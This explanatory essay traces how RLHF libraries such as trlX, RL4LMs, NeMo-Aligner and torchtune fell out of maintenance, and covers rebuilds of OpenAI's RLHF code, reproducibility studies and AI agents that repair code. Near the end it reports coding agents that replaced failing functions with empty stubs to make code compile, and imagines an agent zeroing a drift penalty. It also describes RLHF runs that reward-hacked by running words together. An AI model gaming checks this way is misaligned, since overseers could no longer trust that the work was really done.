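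The records of which versions to install conflict. Ecosyste.ms lists exact versions for eight packages, including Transformers 4.21.2. The release notes for 0.7.0 list a later limit of 4.27.1, then a general upgrade of the dependencies. The README's installation instructions don't specify a PyTorch version, but the same release notes mention 2.0.0. It is safest to use the requirements file from the same commit as the code and start with PyTorch 2.0.0.

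RL4LMs stopped working with current software much sooner. The Allen Institute for AI (`allenai` on GitHub) published it in 2022 and had tested it in more than 2,000 experiments on tasks such as summarisation and translation. allenai's *RL4LMs* page dates version 0.2.0 to 23 November 2022. The only later version, 0.2.1, made minor changes to logging. In January 2025, RepositoryStats' *allenai / RL4LMs* listed a total of 81 commits, the latest about a year old, and the project's page still shows 81.

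NLPO (Natural Language Policy Optimization) is a version of PPO that restricts which tokens the policy can choose. A second copy of the policy, updated periodically, ranks the possible next tokens. NLPO keeps the most likely ones until their total probability reaches a threshold and excludes the rest. If the copy gives four tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and the threshold is 0.9, the policy can choose only among the first three. With a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, this removes most of the options. Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues introduced NLPO in 2022 and reported that it was more stable than PPO and performed better.

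The RL4LMs developers built their algorithms on Stable-Baselines3, a general reinforcement learning library, so changes to it, Transformers or PyTorch could affect their code. Ecosyste.ms' *allenai/RL4LMs issues and pull requests* lists a user's warning, soon after version 0.2.0, that the package didn't work with Transformers 4.25.1. Others reported installation errors involving PyTorch and asked for an upgrade to PyTorch 2.0.

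Outsiders also proposed repairs to RL4LMs. On 1 February 2023, one proposed a fix for a Stable-Baselines3 class that no longer accepted the argument `create_eval_env`. On 1 March 2024, another, `Kripner`, proposed updating the whole library to current versions of its dependencies. allenai's *Pull requests* page lists both proposals as open. Outsiders have therefore done much of the work of reviving RL4LMs, but the official code doesn't include it. Users would have to find the changes in the open pull requests and judge whether they are correct. People who had taken over other projects described this access problem to Avelino and colleagues.

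The evidence of later interest is slightly better for NLPO than for ILQL. In 2023 a user reported an error in the NLPO code, and in about September 2024 another asked which version of `pip` to install with. The error report shows that somebody tried to run the method, but not that they succeeded.

RL4VLM trains models that handle both images and text. Its developers archived it because they had trouble maintaining its package dependencies, according to SourcePulse's *RL4VLM* page, and advised people to use newer models and adapt the rest themselves. The developers of the other two projects did not say that dependencies had made them stop.

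### NeMo-Aligner and torchtune: official replacements

NVIDIA stopped actively maintaining NeMo-Aligner on 15 May 2025 and told users to switch to NeMo RL. In the notice, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *nemo-aligner*, NVIDIA recommended NeMo RL for its Hugging Face integration, optimisations and use of Ray, but didn't say what was wrong with the old library. NVIDIA made the repository read-only on 19 November 2025. The last release, 0.7.0, followed a preliminary version dated 19 February 2025.

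The library ended because its sponsor chose to put its effort elsewhere, not because it was short of developers. In the last year for which Ecosyste.ms has figures, 26 people made 165 of the project's 230 commits, so no bus factor would have predicted its end.

SteerLM turns preference training into supervised fine-tuning. Developers train a model to rate answers on attributes such as helpfulness and humour, and use it to label a large set of examples. They then fine-tune a language model on these examples, with the ratings included in the prompts, so that it learns to write answers that match them. A user can later ask for high helpfulness and low humour, for example, by putting those ratings in the prompt.

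NVIDIA's interest in SteerLM appears to have faded before the library stopped. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of nemo-aligner* lists SteerLM among the main features of version 0.1.0. Versions 0.2.0 and 0.3.1 let users train it with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only small matrices added to a frozen model. The notes for 0.4.0 to 0.7.0 don't mention SteerLM, although NVIDIA added four other methods in that period, including KTO and REINFORCE.

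The notice that recommends NeMo RL doesn't say whether SteerLM moved there. TRL has no SteerLM trainer, but its `SFTTrainer` can handle the method's last stage, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on specially written prompts. Users would still need the model that rates the attributes, and would have to write the ratings in exactly the same format during training and use. NeMo-Aligner's code and data scripts remain useful as a reference for those details.

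They are also easier to run than the trlX or RL4LMs code, because NVIDIA published a container with each release. The choice of release matters, though. In 0.2.0 the developers changed how they shuffled training data and warned that runs with identical settings would no longer give the same results. In 0.7.0 they fixed a bug, introduced in 0.6.0, that affected whether training with one of the optimizers converged. The 0.7.0 notes also report that DPO runs occasionally diverged when users combined context parallelism, which splits long inputs among GPUs, with sequence packing, which joins several short examples into one sequence to avoid padding. The developers were still investigating when they wrote the notes, but they can't continue in the repository now that it is read-only, so users are left with the suggested workarounds.

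The PyTorch team began torchtune in late 2023 for people who could afford only a few GPUs. Its last release, 0.6.1 in spring 2025, contains a single fix, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of torchtune*. Later that year a maintainer, ebsmothers, announced in *The future of torchtune* that active development would stop immediately. By then torchtune had more than 150 contributors and 21 training recipes. The stated reason was that the field had moved towards larger scale, agents and reinforcement learning. The team would build a new product for these in a new repository, and fix critical bugs and security problems in torchtune during 2025.

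The new product was probably torchforge, a reinforcement learning library that the PyTorch team presented in *Introducing torchforge* on 22 October 2025. Its developers warned that it was experimental and that its interfaces might change. Developers at Intel, who had been adapting torchforge to Intel's GPUs, soon noticed that activity had slowed while another PyTorch project, torchtitan, had gained its own version of GRPO. They asked `felipemello1`, who had also signed the torchtune notice, which of the two they should work on. According to SourcePulse's *torchforge* page, development has now paused and moved into torchtitan. If so, a torchtune user who waited for the replacement and adopted it would have had to move twice.

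The methods were in little danger of being lost, because other libraries also implement PPO, DPO and GRPO. In version 0.6.0, while torchtune was still active, its developers removed SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. Hugging Face lists TRL and another library, OAT, as supporting SimPO.

torchtune also kept running after development stopped. Obozov, Griot and colleagues (2026), in *torchtune*, published benchmarks that include DPO training of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory. The Qwen3 models came out in late April 2025, so the runs date from about the time of the last release or later. torchtune processed 782 tokens per second. Axolotl, which is still maintained, ran out of memory with the standard optimizer and managed 186 with one that saves memory. Obozov and colleagues are torchtune's developers and the two optimizers differ,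 so this is not a neutral contest, but it shows that a library can work well after its developers have left it.

torchtune's design may help it age. It doesn't depend on Transformers, because its developers wrote their own versions of each model in PyTorch. An update such as Transformers 5 therefore can't break those models. The disadvantage is that somebody has to write each new model by hand. Volunteers did this for Gemma 2 and Phi 4, but the team has said it will add no new features to the library. An existing experiment may keep working for years while the list of supported models falls further behind.

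### What downloads, stars and commits measure

On 31 March 2026, almost a year after its last release, torchtune had 370,900 downloads a month. OpenRLHF had 3,600, and its maintainers had published a release the day before. Both figures come from the comparison in Hugging Face's post on TRL v1.0, which TRL's own developers compiled:

| Library | Downloads a month | GitHub stars | Last release | Last commit |
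|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | 3.0 million | 17,800 | Same day | 1 day earlier |
| torchtune | 370,900 | 5,700 | 11 months earlier | 1 week earlier |
| Tinker | 363,300 | 3,000 | None | 1 day earlier |
| veRL | 101,600 | 20,200 | 1 week earlier | Same day |
| LLaMA-Factory | 25,600 | 69,000 | 3 months earlier | 1 day earlier |
| OpenRLHF | 3,600 | 9,200 | 1 day earlier | 1 day earlier |
| OAT | 218 | 600 | 3 months earlier | 8 weeks earlier |
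| PRIME-RL | Not available | 1,200 | 7 weeks earlier | Same day |
| PipelineRL | Not available | 400 | None | 3 weeks earlier |

torchtune's downloads are about 103 times OpenRLHF's, but a few automated systems could account for a large part of the gap. Suppose a company's test system builds a fresh environment 50 times a day and installs torchtune each time. That makes 1,500 downloads a month, so fewer than 250 such systems would produce torchtune's whole total. A script that pins version 0.6.1 will go on fetching it whether or not anybody maintains the library. Other packages that list torchtune as a requirement would add downloads by people who never use it directly.

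PyPI's counts also exclude people who follow the trlX and RL4LMs READMEs and copy the code from GitHub. NVIDIA recommended using NeMo-Aligner through its containers, where it comes preinstalled, so the library's 211 monthly PyPI downloads exclude everyone who did so.

The other columns can also mislead. Tinker, a cloud service for training models, has hundreds of thousands of downloads but no release in the table, so the release column probably counts only releases published on GitHub. RL4LMs would also have no release by that measure, despite its version numbers. Recent commits are weak evidence of active development. torchtune had one a week before the comparison, months after its team had stopped work on new features, and SourcePulse recorded a commit to torchforge from the day before but listed its development as paused on the same page. trlX gained 244 stars in a year when nobody changed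 its code.

How maintainers respond to other people would warn a prospective user better than any figure in the table. trlX has seven unanswered issues, and RL4LMs has a year-old fix that nobody has merged. But this test would have given no warning about NeMo-Aligner, where developers merged 212 pull requests in the last recorded year.

### Which methods found another home

The methods that outlived these four libraries already had other homes when the libraries stopped. The table compares the three rarer methods with DPO, which NeMo-Aligner and torchtune both carried:

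| Method | Library that stopped | Last release | Where the method is now | Signs of later use | Likely reason for its fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | trlX | 0.7.0, 2023 | Old repository | Activity around trlX, none tied to ILQL | Nobody moved it to a major library |
| NLPO | RL4LMs | 0.2.1, after November 2022 | Old repository and an unmerged update | Error report in 2023, installation attempt in 2024 | Nobody merged the repairs |
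| SteerLM | NeMo-Aligner | 0.7.0, 2025 | Read-only repository and containers | Unknown | NVIDIA had turned to other methods |
| DPO | NeMo-Aligner, torchtune | 2025 | TRL, OpenRLHF and others | Widespread | Several libraries already had it |

Implementation in several libraries can't fully explain why a method survives, because it is partly a result of the method's success. The difficulty of implementing and running a method also matters. DPO needs little more than supervised fine-tuning code, and the resulting model needs no special code to run. ILQL needs special code even after training. NLPO needs an additional copy of the policy and, in its only well-known version, a reinforcement learning library that TRL, OpenRLHF and veRL don't use. TRL's maintainers weigh usage against the effort of upkeep, which makes it harder to justify keeping a method that has few users and needs its own code.

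None of this shows that the lost methods were worse. PPO clearly replaced TRPO, an older algorithm in RL4LMs, because PPO's inventors designed it to keep TRPO's benefits in a much simpler form. Nobody made a comparable case for replacing NLPO. Its inventors reported that it beat PPO, yet PPO survived. The top-p filter in a rollout engine provides part of NLPO's effect by discarding unlikely tokens, but it acts only when the model writes its answers, while NLPO also restricts tokens during the training update.

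ILQL may have been replaced by DPO for most users and lost for a few. DPO appeared in 2023, the year of trlX's last release, and met much of the same need for training on fixed data, so a developer choosing what to add to a library could reasonably have preferred it. However, DPO is not a direct substitute for someone who has numerical scores but no pairs of answers.

Four libraries are too few to estimate a general survival rate, and these are among the easiest to find. trlX has more than 4,600 stars and torchtune 5,700. Methods published in small repositories have probably fared worse, since fewer outsiders would notice a failure or offer a fix. But companies may keep private versions of ILQL or NLPO, so the table could overstate how much has been lost.

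A fair comparison of ILQL with DPO on the same data would help settle whether users lost anything of value. This would first require getting trlX running or rebuilding ILQL from its code and paper.

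## Attempts to rerun or rebuild old code

In 2023 Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra, who had started TRL, got OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code running again and rebuilt it in PyTorch. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes the work. The original code, `lm-human-preferences`, was written in TensorFlow 1. With the original running, the team could check the new version against it step by step.

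### Getting the 2019 code to run

The original program ran only on a machine with eight 32-gigabyte V100 GPUs, which only Amazon's cloud service offered, at $31.21 an hour. The program splits each large batch across eight GPUs and can't process it in smaller pieces, so a single GPU runs out of memory. Eight 16-gigabyte V100s also run out. The newer A100 has more memory, but it needs versions of CUDA that don't work with TensorFlow 1, which the program uses.

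Some of OpenAI's data had been lost or corrupted, so the team substituted similar datasets from Hugging Face. The replacement for the book collection was already split into sentences, so they turned off the step that looks for text between two full stops. They couldn't say whether the substitution affected performance.

The team could therefore no longer strictly reproduce OpenAI's results. Instead, they ran the old and new programs under matching conditions on two tasks, which train a model to continue a passage with positive sentiment or with vivid description. The learning curves, which plot reward and other measures during training, were nearly identical. This is good evidence that the new code does what the old code did, but weaker evidence about the 2019 results, since the team no longer had all of the original data.

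The team didn't try to reproduce the 2019 summarisation experiments in full, because training was slow and unreliable. One run took almost four days, with GPU utilisation of only about 30%, and would have cost close to $3,000 at Amazon's price. The reward rose as expected, but the model overfitted, and the team struggled to reproduce the behaviour OpenAI had reported, where the model summarises a text by copying well-chosen sentences.

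### Details that the team found in the code

The 2019 paper does describe some of the finer points. It mentions that OpenAI turned off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, and that an answer without a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens received a fixed reward of −1. For many others, Hugging Face cites only lines of code:

- The program divides the model's raw scores by the sampling temperature before it computes log-probabilities. When the team left this out in an informal test, the policy drifted from the reference model faster than expected and performance got worse.
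- It keeps generating until the answer reaches a fixed length, even after the model has produced the token that marks the end of a text. Transformers can stop at that token, so the team had to override its settings.
- It pads short prompts with a token from outside the normal vocabulary, then renumbers the word positions so that the padding doesn't count.
- The output layer of the value model starts with every weight at zero.
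- Each of the eight GPU processes gets its own random seed for generating answers, but all eight shuffle the dataset with the same seed. The team believes this is a bug.

Anyone rebuilding the method has to decide whether to keep the shuffling bug. A faithful copy should include it, because the code that produced the published results had it, but someone who only wants to use the method would fix it.

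Code can also resolve an ambiguous formula. OpenAI's next RLHF paper, from 2020, gives the starting weights of the reward model's output layer as random draws from $\mathcal{N}(0,\,1/(d+1))$, where $d$ is the width of the model. The code has $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, and Hugging Face calls the paper's version a typo. The difference may only be notation, since the second number in $\mathcal{N}$ often means the variance, and a variance of $1/(d+1)$ equals a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. But PyTorch's function for setting random weights takes a standard deviation. For a model with a width of 1,280, a reader who copied the paper's number into that function would start with weights about 36 times too small.

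### Two versions of Adam

The most surprising difference was in Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the model's weights. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, $m$, and of its square, $v$. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so that weights with small gradients still move at a reasonable pace. A small constant, $\epsilon$, prevents division by zero. Both TensorFlow and PyTorch compute

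$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\hat m_t\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{\sqrt{v_t}+c_t},$$

where $\theta$ is the weight, $\alpha$ the learning rate, $t$ the number of the step, $\hat m_t$ the average gradient after a correction for having started at zero, and $\beta_2$ a constant that is usually 0.999. In TensorFlow $c_t = \epsilon$. In PyTorch $c_t = \epsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$, which is only about 3% of $\epsilon$ at the first step and reaches 80% after 1,000 steps.

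The effect depends on the size of the gradient. With $\epsilon = 0.00001$, if a weight's first gradient is 0.01, PyTorch moves the weight by 0.999 times the learning rate and TensorFlow by 0.97 times, a difference that hardly matters. If the first gradient is 0.00001, PyTorch moves it by 0.5 times the learning rate and TensorFlow by 0.03 times, a sixteenfold difference. Both versions are legitimate, since the original Adam paper contains both formulas.

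To measure the effect on RLHF, the team recorded the prompts, answers and rewards from a run of OpenAI's program and trained on the same records with PyTorch's Adam and with their own PyTorch copy of TensorFlow's. After two epochs (passes over the batch), the policies had changed by these amounts:

| | TensorFlow's Adam, original program | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow's Adam, copied into PyTorch |
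|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence from the policy before training | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of probability ratios that PPO clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest ratio of new to old token probability | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

KL divergence, the average log-probability ratio that the drift penalty also uses, was more than six times as large with PyTorch's Adam. PPO's clipping discourages large changes but doesn't forbid them, so ratios such as 1.81 can still occur.

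The choice of Adam implementation made little difference to performance in the smallest GPT-2 model. In GPT-2 XL, the largest, PyTorch's version caused spikes in drift, and the KL divergence reached 17.5 in one run, compared with the target of 6 in OpenAI's settings for these tasks.

Someone who rebuilt the method in PyTorch with the same learning rate and $\epsilon$ would have had no reason to suspect a problem, because the script would finish normally and a trial on a small model would look fine. The team could trace the difference to Adam because they had the old program's numbers for the same batch. Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024) later presented the work at a machine-learning conference, with versions in PyTorch and JAX.

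### The TL;DR reproduction

Five months after the first post, Huang and a larger team published a successful reproduction of OpenAI's later work on summarisation, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024). In the original 2020 paper, Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary labelled "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), and these summaries served as the examples of good ones.

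This time the team wrote the whole pipeline from scratch with Transformers and DeepSpeed, using OpenAI's code, data and released model for reference. They trained openly available Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and repeated each stage of training with four random seeds. OpenAI had searched for a good learning rate at each stage, but Huang and colleagues used the same rate throughout so that others could repeat the work without a search.

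The results improved with size, as OpenAI had reported:

| Model size | Reward model's accuracy on held-out human comparisons | Reward model's agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8% | About 40% |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% | 72.6% |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% | 76.7% |

GPT-3.5 preferred summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter PPO model to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger model sizes also beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model, though their size gave them an advantage. PPO summaries tended to be longer, which can sway a judge, but they still beat those from supervised fine-tuning when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar relative length.

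The team reproduced the improvement with model size but didn't try to match OpenAI's exact figures. They used different models and replaced OpenAI's human judges with GPT-3.5. For someone who wants to reuse the method, reproducing the trend is probably more useful than matching the figures, because it shows that PPO still works on models that did not exist in 2020.

Two of the runs with the smallest model earned higher rewards than the others, even after the penalty for drift, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. The models had learned to run words together without spaces. A researcher who chose the best run by reward would have picked one of these two.

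Even with OpenAI's code, data and a trained model, the team had to guess at some of the procedure. OpenAI trained for a million episodes (one episode is one prompt and its answer), but the dataset has only 116,722 training posts, so the team assumed that OpenAI had gone through it about 8.6 times, reshuffling after each pass. They also suspected that summaries without an end-of-text token received a fixed score of −1, because the 2019 code used a similar rule. OpenAI explained little about how it divided the comparison data into batches, and the smallest reward model's accuracy varied from 51% to 77% between batches.

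Some habits that are common today would have spoiled the reproduction. For example, many developers also use the end-of-text token for padding. Training software usually ignores padding, so the model never learns to produce that token and often keeps writing after the summary is complete. The team used a separate padding token.

Old code also doesn't show which of its steps matter. The 2019 program "whitens" rewards, or rescales them by their spread within each batch. Huang and colleagues trained with and without this step. Whitening led to shorter summaries, which GPT-3.5 judged worse, but summaries of similar relative length were about equally good with or without it. A newcomer who copied all of the 2019 code would have included whitening and got a lower score.

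### What the rebuilders already knew

The TL;DR team was very well prepared for this work. In 2022 Huang led *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, a similar study of PPO before its use on language models, with Weixun Wang, who later joined the team. Huang and another team member, Lewis Tunstall, are among TRL's credited authors. Michael Noukhovitch had already published evidence for starting the value model from the reward model, which the TL;DR pipeline does. Hugging Face supplied the computing cluster, and the team trained on machines with eight H100s, GPUs two generations newer than the V100.

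Their experience mattered most when nothing had visibly gone wrong. A newcomer who saw the KL divergence climb would probably look for a mistake in their own code, or lower the learning rate until the curve looked better. It takes some confidence to suspect that PyTorch's Adam differs from TensorFlow's and to build an experiment that isolates the difference. Recognising that the 1-billion-parameter runs had failed also took judgement, because somebody had to distrust a rising reward and read the summaries.

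The next person to try has much more help, because Huang and colleagues published 25 implementation details, their source code, and the trained models and logs for every seed, including those that failed. A newcomer can use these to see what a healthy run looks like before paying for one. But the new code depends on 2024 versions of Transformers and DeepSpeed, so it will need the same kind of upkeep as the libraries.

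The two projects can't show how often such attempts succeed, because a team that spent a month on `lm-human-preferences` and gave up would have had little to publish. Larger studies avoid part of this problem by rerunning published code whether or not it works. Neither account reports how many hours of work the rebuild took, or compares the experts with newcomers to the field.

### Rerunning notebooks and R scripts at scale

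Samuel and Mietchen (2023), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, tested code that accompanied biomedical papers. A Jupyter notebook combines code with its output and explanatory text, so a program can rerun the code and compare the new output with the saved one. Their automated system found notebooks on GitHub, installed the listed dependencies and ran the code without human repairs. Samuel and Mietchen (2022) reported a 2021 run of the same system.

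| | 2021 run | 2023 run |
|---|---|---|
| Python notebooks with a list of dependencies | 4,169 | 15,817 |
| Dependencies installed | 2,684 (64%) | 10,388 (66%) |
| Ran without an error | 396 (9%) | 1,203 (8%) |
| Gave identical results | 245 (6%) | 879 (6%) |

The percentages are shares of the notebooks in the first row. They barely changed in two years, but the 2023 run covered nearly four times as many notebooks, many of them new, so comparing the runs doesn't measure how fast a given notebook decays.

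Of the notebooks that ran without an error in 2023, 27% (324) gave different results from those the researchers had saved. The comparison was strict, and some of the differences may be harmless, such as a changed date or random number.

Incomplete lists of dependencies seem to have caused most of the errors. According to the journal version of *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, 6,588 executions failed because Python couldn't find or import a module. Another 1,249 failed because of a missing file or a similar problem, such as a data path that existed only on the original researcher's computer. All 49 GitHub repositories that were missing in 2021 were still missing in 2023.

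Before the second run, Samuel and Mietchen also had to fix the testing system because of changed dependencies, deprecated features and incompatible versions. The first run took five days and the second took 43, partly because of the larger sample and partly because of a power failure and storage problems at the university's computing centre.

In an earlier study of notebooks across GitHub, a higher share ran but a similar share produced the original results. *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility* gives the figures as 24% and 4%. The earlier study ran the cells of each notebook in the order its user had last run them, and this order can affect the results.

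The best evidence on repairs comes from R, a language for statistics. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (Trisovic, Lau and colleagues, 2021) tested the R scripts in 2,109 sets of research files from the Harvard Dataverse archive, published between 2010 and July 2020, nearly all from 2015 onwards. The team tried each script in three versions of R and counted it as a success if it ran in any of them.

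Of the scripts that either finished or crashed within the time limit, 25% succeeded without changes. The team then applied simple automatic repairs, which removed file paths specific to one computer, standardised the text encoding and installed missing packages. These repairs raised the success rate to 40%. (The paper's abstract gives a crash rate of 56% after repairs, but the totals imply 60%.) Most of the remaining crashes had more complicated causes, including incompatible package versions.

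These rates exclude the scripts that hit the time limit, about half of the total. If all of them had eventually crashed, the success rate would have been 12% before repairs and 20% after. Trisovic and colleagues checked the results of only three sets of files, too few to estimate how often results match the originals. Two printed numbers but couldn't produce their plots in the test system, and the third matched its original output except for small differences in some decimals.

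Age didn't predict failure well in either field. Trisovic and colleagues found no significant relationship between the year of publication and the version of R that worked, possibly because the test always installed the newest packages, even with old versions of R. Errors were most frequent in notebooks from papers published in 2021, two years before the test.

### How far these rates apply to RLHF

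A library such as TRL should do better than these scripts because its maintainers test their code and try to keep it working for other people, whereas most of the researchers had finished with theirs when they published it. An automated test also stops at the first missing module, which a person could often install in a minute, so the 6% and 40% are pessimistic estimates of what a determined user could achieve.

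These tests were much less demanding than an RLHF run, however. Samuel and Mietchen used an ordinary two-processor node. Trisovic and colleagues stopped each script after an hour, so a run of OpenAI's 2019 summarisation code would have timed out. Neither study needed eight GPUs of a particular model, or a training library and rollout engine whose probabilities match.

Samuel and Mietchen could also require identical output, whereas a test of an RLHF rerun has to allow some tolerance, because even the same seed may not give the same model on different hardware. The studies are most informative about the early grades of survival, installing and running. They suggest that unmaintained code often fails at these stages, but they can't provide a failure rate for RLHF code.

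Cost has discouraged researchers from running this kind of test on modern machine-learning code. *ReproRepo* (2026) introduces a system for checking whether others could reproduce a paper from its published code. Running the code would often have required GPUs, large datasets and paid outside services, so the experiments used AI agents that predicted what would prevent a reproduction by only reading the paper and the files. An agent could spot an unlisted dependency this way, but it could not have measured the drift that PyTorch's Adam caused in GPT-2 XL without running the code.

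### AI agents as repairers

Much of the work of reviving old code is running commands, reading the errors and editing files until something works. AI agents can already do this well enough to make revivals easier, but the published tests cover scientific code that is quite different from an RLHF library.

*Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (Shah, 2026) tested repairs to controlled failures in five R-based studies that were known to reproduce fully. Shah aimed to address failures ranging from missing packages to gaps in the logic of an analysis. A repair counted only if the output matched the correct output, so an agent couldn't succeed by deleting the line that crashed. Shah concluded that agents can substantially reduce the manual work. The test covered only five studies, and because all of them were known to reproduce, it was easier than reviving code that nobody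 has run for years.

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce specific scientific claims. Anthropic's Claude Code with the Opus model succeeded on 53% of the tasks. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded on 23%, the lowest rate of the five combinations tested. When the agents started from existing code and other files, success rates ranged from 37% to 71%. These figures date from May 2026, and newer models may do better.

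Agents did better when they started from existing files, which supports publishing code, since an agent that has the program doesn't need to guess the procedure from a paper. But the agents still failed on at least 29% of those tasks. Part of the difficulty was deciding whether the output supported the claim. Huang and colleagues faced the same problem with runs that had high rewards but unreadable summaries.

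### The Bun port, and why RL training is harder to check

Jarred Sumner used agents on a much larger scale in May 2026. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and includes a package installer and other tools. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he moved all 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner now works there. He used an unreleased version of one of Anthropic's models, and as an employee he had a reason to present the result favourably.

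Sumner first spent about three hours working with the model on rules for translating Zig into Rust, and tried them on three files. Agents then translated all 1,448 files. One agent wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for mistakes, seeing the changes but not the writer's reasoning. Up to about 64 agents worked at once. They fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, got the basic commands to run, and then worked through the failing tests. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

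Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same suite could check both the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests that made nearly 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first complete test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all platforms, with none removed or skipped.

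Some outside evidence supports the account. Willison (2026) searched the Claude Code program that Anthropic distributes and found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun. This confirms that Anthropic put the new version into wide use, but it doesn't show how long the port took or how many faults the new version has.

Sumner lists 19 known regressions that the tests missed, all since fixed, and attributes most of them to code that looked the same in Zig and Rust but behaved differently. In one case, a line inside a Zig assertion (a check that a condition holds) always ran, but Rust left the equivalent line out of the release build. Part of the development server then failed for users, although it had worked in the developers' own builds. PyTorch's Adam caused the same kind of trouble because it had a familiar name and the same settings but used different arithmetic.

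A test for Bun can usually check for a right answer in seconds, such as the correct output for a given file, but a complete reinforcement learning run has no right answer to check. Reward, the obvious measure, can go up while the model gets worse, as it did in the two failed TL;DR runs. A fairer measure, such as the share of comparisons a model wins, varies from seed to seed.

As an illustration with an invented figure, suppose that the win rate of correct runs varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If a team trains four models with the old code and four with the new, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

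$$3 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}} \approx 2.1 \text{ points}.$$

With so few runs, the team could be reasonably confident of a difference only if the new code scored about 5 points better or worse. Sixteen runs of each version would lower this threshold to a little over 2 points, at four times the cost. Bun's agents could rerun their tests after every repair, but training 32 models each time an agent changes a line would be too expensive.

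Agents are also liable to pass a weak check without doing the intended work. When told to make the code compile, Sumner's agents at one stage replaced functions that had errors with empty ones, which the tests would have exposed later. In an RLHF library, an agent could replace the function that computes the drift penalty with one that always returns zero. The script would then run without an error, and the reward might even rise faster.

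Ordinary tests can still cover much of an RLHF library. Given a fixed batch of prompts, answers and rewards, the rebuilt code should produce the same log-probabilities, advantages, loss and weights after one update as the old program, to within rounding. Huang, Liu and von Werra tested their optimiser in roughly this way, with records from the original code. Such tests take minutes and would catch an empty penalty function or the wrong version of Adam. A team would still need full training runs to find faults that build up over thousands of updates, but could leave those runs until the end.

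None of these agents had to repair an old RLHF library, so their success rates don't show whether an agent could bring trlX or RL4LMs up to date. An agent could probably make most of the edits to RL4LMs, especially since an outsider has already proposed an update to its dependencies. Checking that NLPO still behaves as it did in 2022 would require a record of its original behavior. Huang, Liu and von Werra published their records of the original `lm-human-preferences` run as a dataset. Somebody would probably have to create a similar record for RL4LMs by running the old version on hardware that still supports it.

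## What code records and what it leaves out

The argument that publishing code preserves a training method has four premises:

1. The code and the data stay available.
2. Somebody can rebuild the environment in which the code ran.
3. A new run gives a result that people familiar with the original would recognise.
4. A reader who can't consult the authors can understand the code and change it.

lgatto, in *The tragic death of open source research software*, lists failures in almost the same order, from a program that has disappeared to one that runs on a user's data and returns nonsense. The premises also roughly follow the four grades of survival. The best-known objections to the last two premises come from outside machine learning, from studies of people who built lasers, compilers and nuclear weapons.

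### Keeping the code and the data

The owner of a GitHub repository can delete it at any time, and 49 repositories were no longer available by the time Samuel and Mietchen ran their notebook study. Inria, the French national institute for computer science, launched the Software Heritage archive in 2016 to limit such losses. The archive copies public source code and its change history from GitHub, PyPI and other sites, and gives each file and snapshot an identifier calculated from its contents. If a paper cites that identifier, a reader can check that an archived copy of a trainer is the one the researchers used. Anyone can also submit a repository for archiving.

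Software Heritage is a good answer for source code, but it helps less with the rest of an RLHF experiment because it doesn't set out to collect training data, model weights or container images. Some of the data that OpenAI's 2019 code needed disappeared while the code was still available.

An archived repository also lacks bug reports and reviewers' comments, which GitHub stores separately from the source files. These can contain facts about a method that appear nowhere else. For example, Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a page of TRL's documentation, lists settings for reproducing published experiments. For GSPO, a variant of GRPO that compares the probabilities of whole answers, the penalty for drifting from the reference model is set to zero. The source for this setting is a comment on a pull request in veRL's GitHub repository. The link uses the repository's old address, under `volcengine`.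 GitHub redirects old addresses, but this redirect will stop working if `volcengine` creates another repository called `verl`.

### Hinsen on software collapse

Konrad Hinsen, a computational scientist at France's national research centre, dislikes the phrase "software rot". A program's text doesn't decay with age. It stops working because the software underneath it changes, much as an earthquake brings down a sound house. Hinsen (2017), in *Sustainable software and reproducible research*, calls this software collapse and divides scientific software into four layers, each of which depends on all those below it. An RLHF run has a counterpart for each:

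| Layer, from the top | Hinsen's examples | In an RLHF run |
|---|---|---|
| Project-specific software | Scripts, notebooks | A launch script, a veRL recipe |
| Discipline-specific software | Tools that a research community writes for itself | TRL, OpenRLHF, veRL |
| Scientific infrastructure | NumPy, LAPACK | PyTorch, NumPy |
| Non-scientific infrastructure | Operating systems, compilers | Linux, Python, CUDA |

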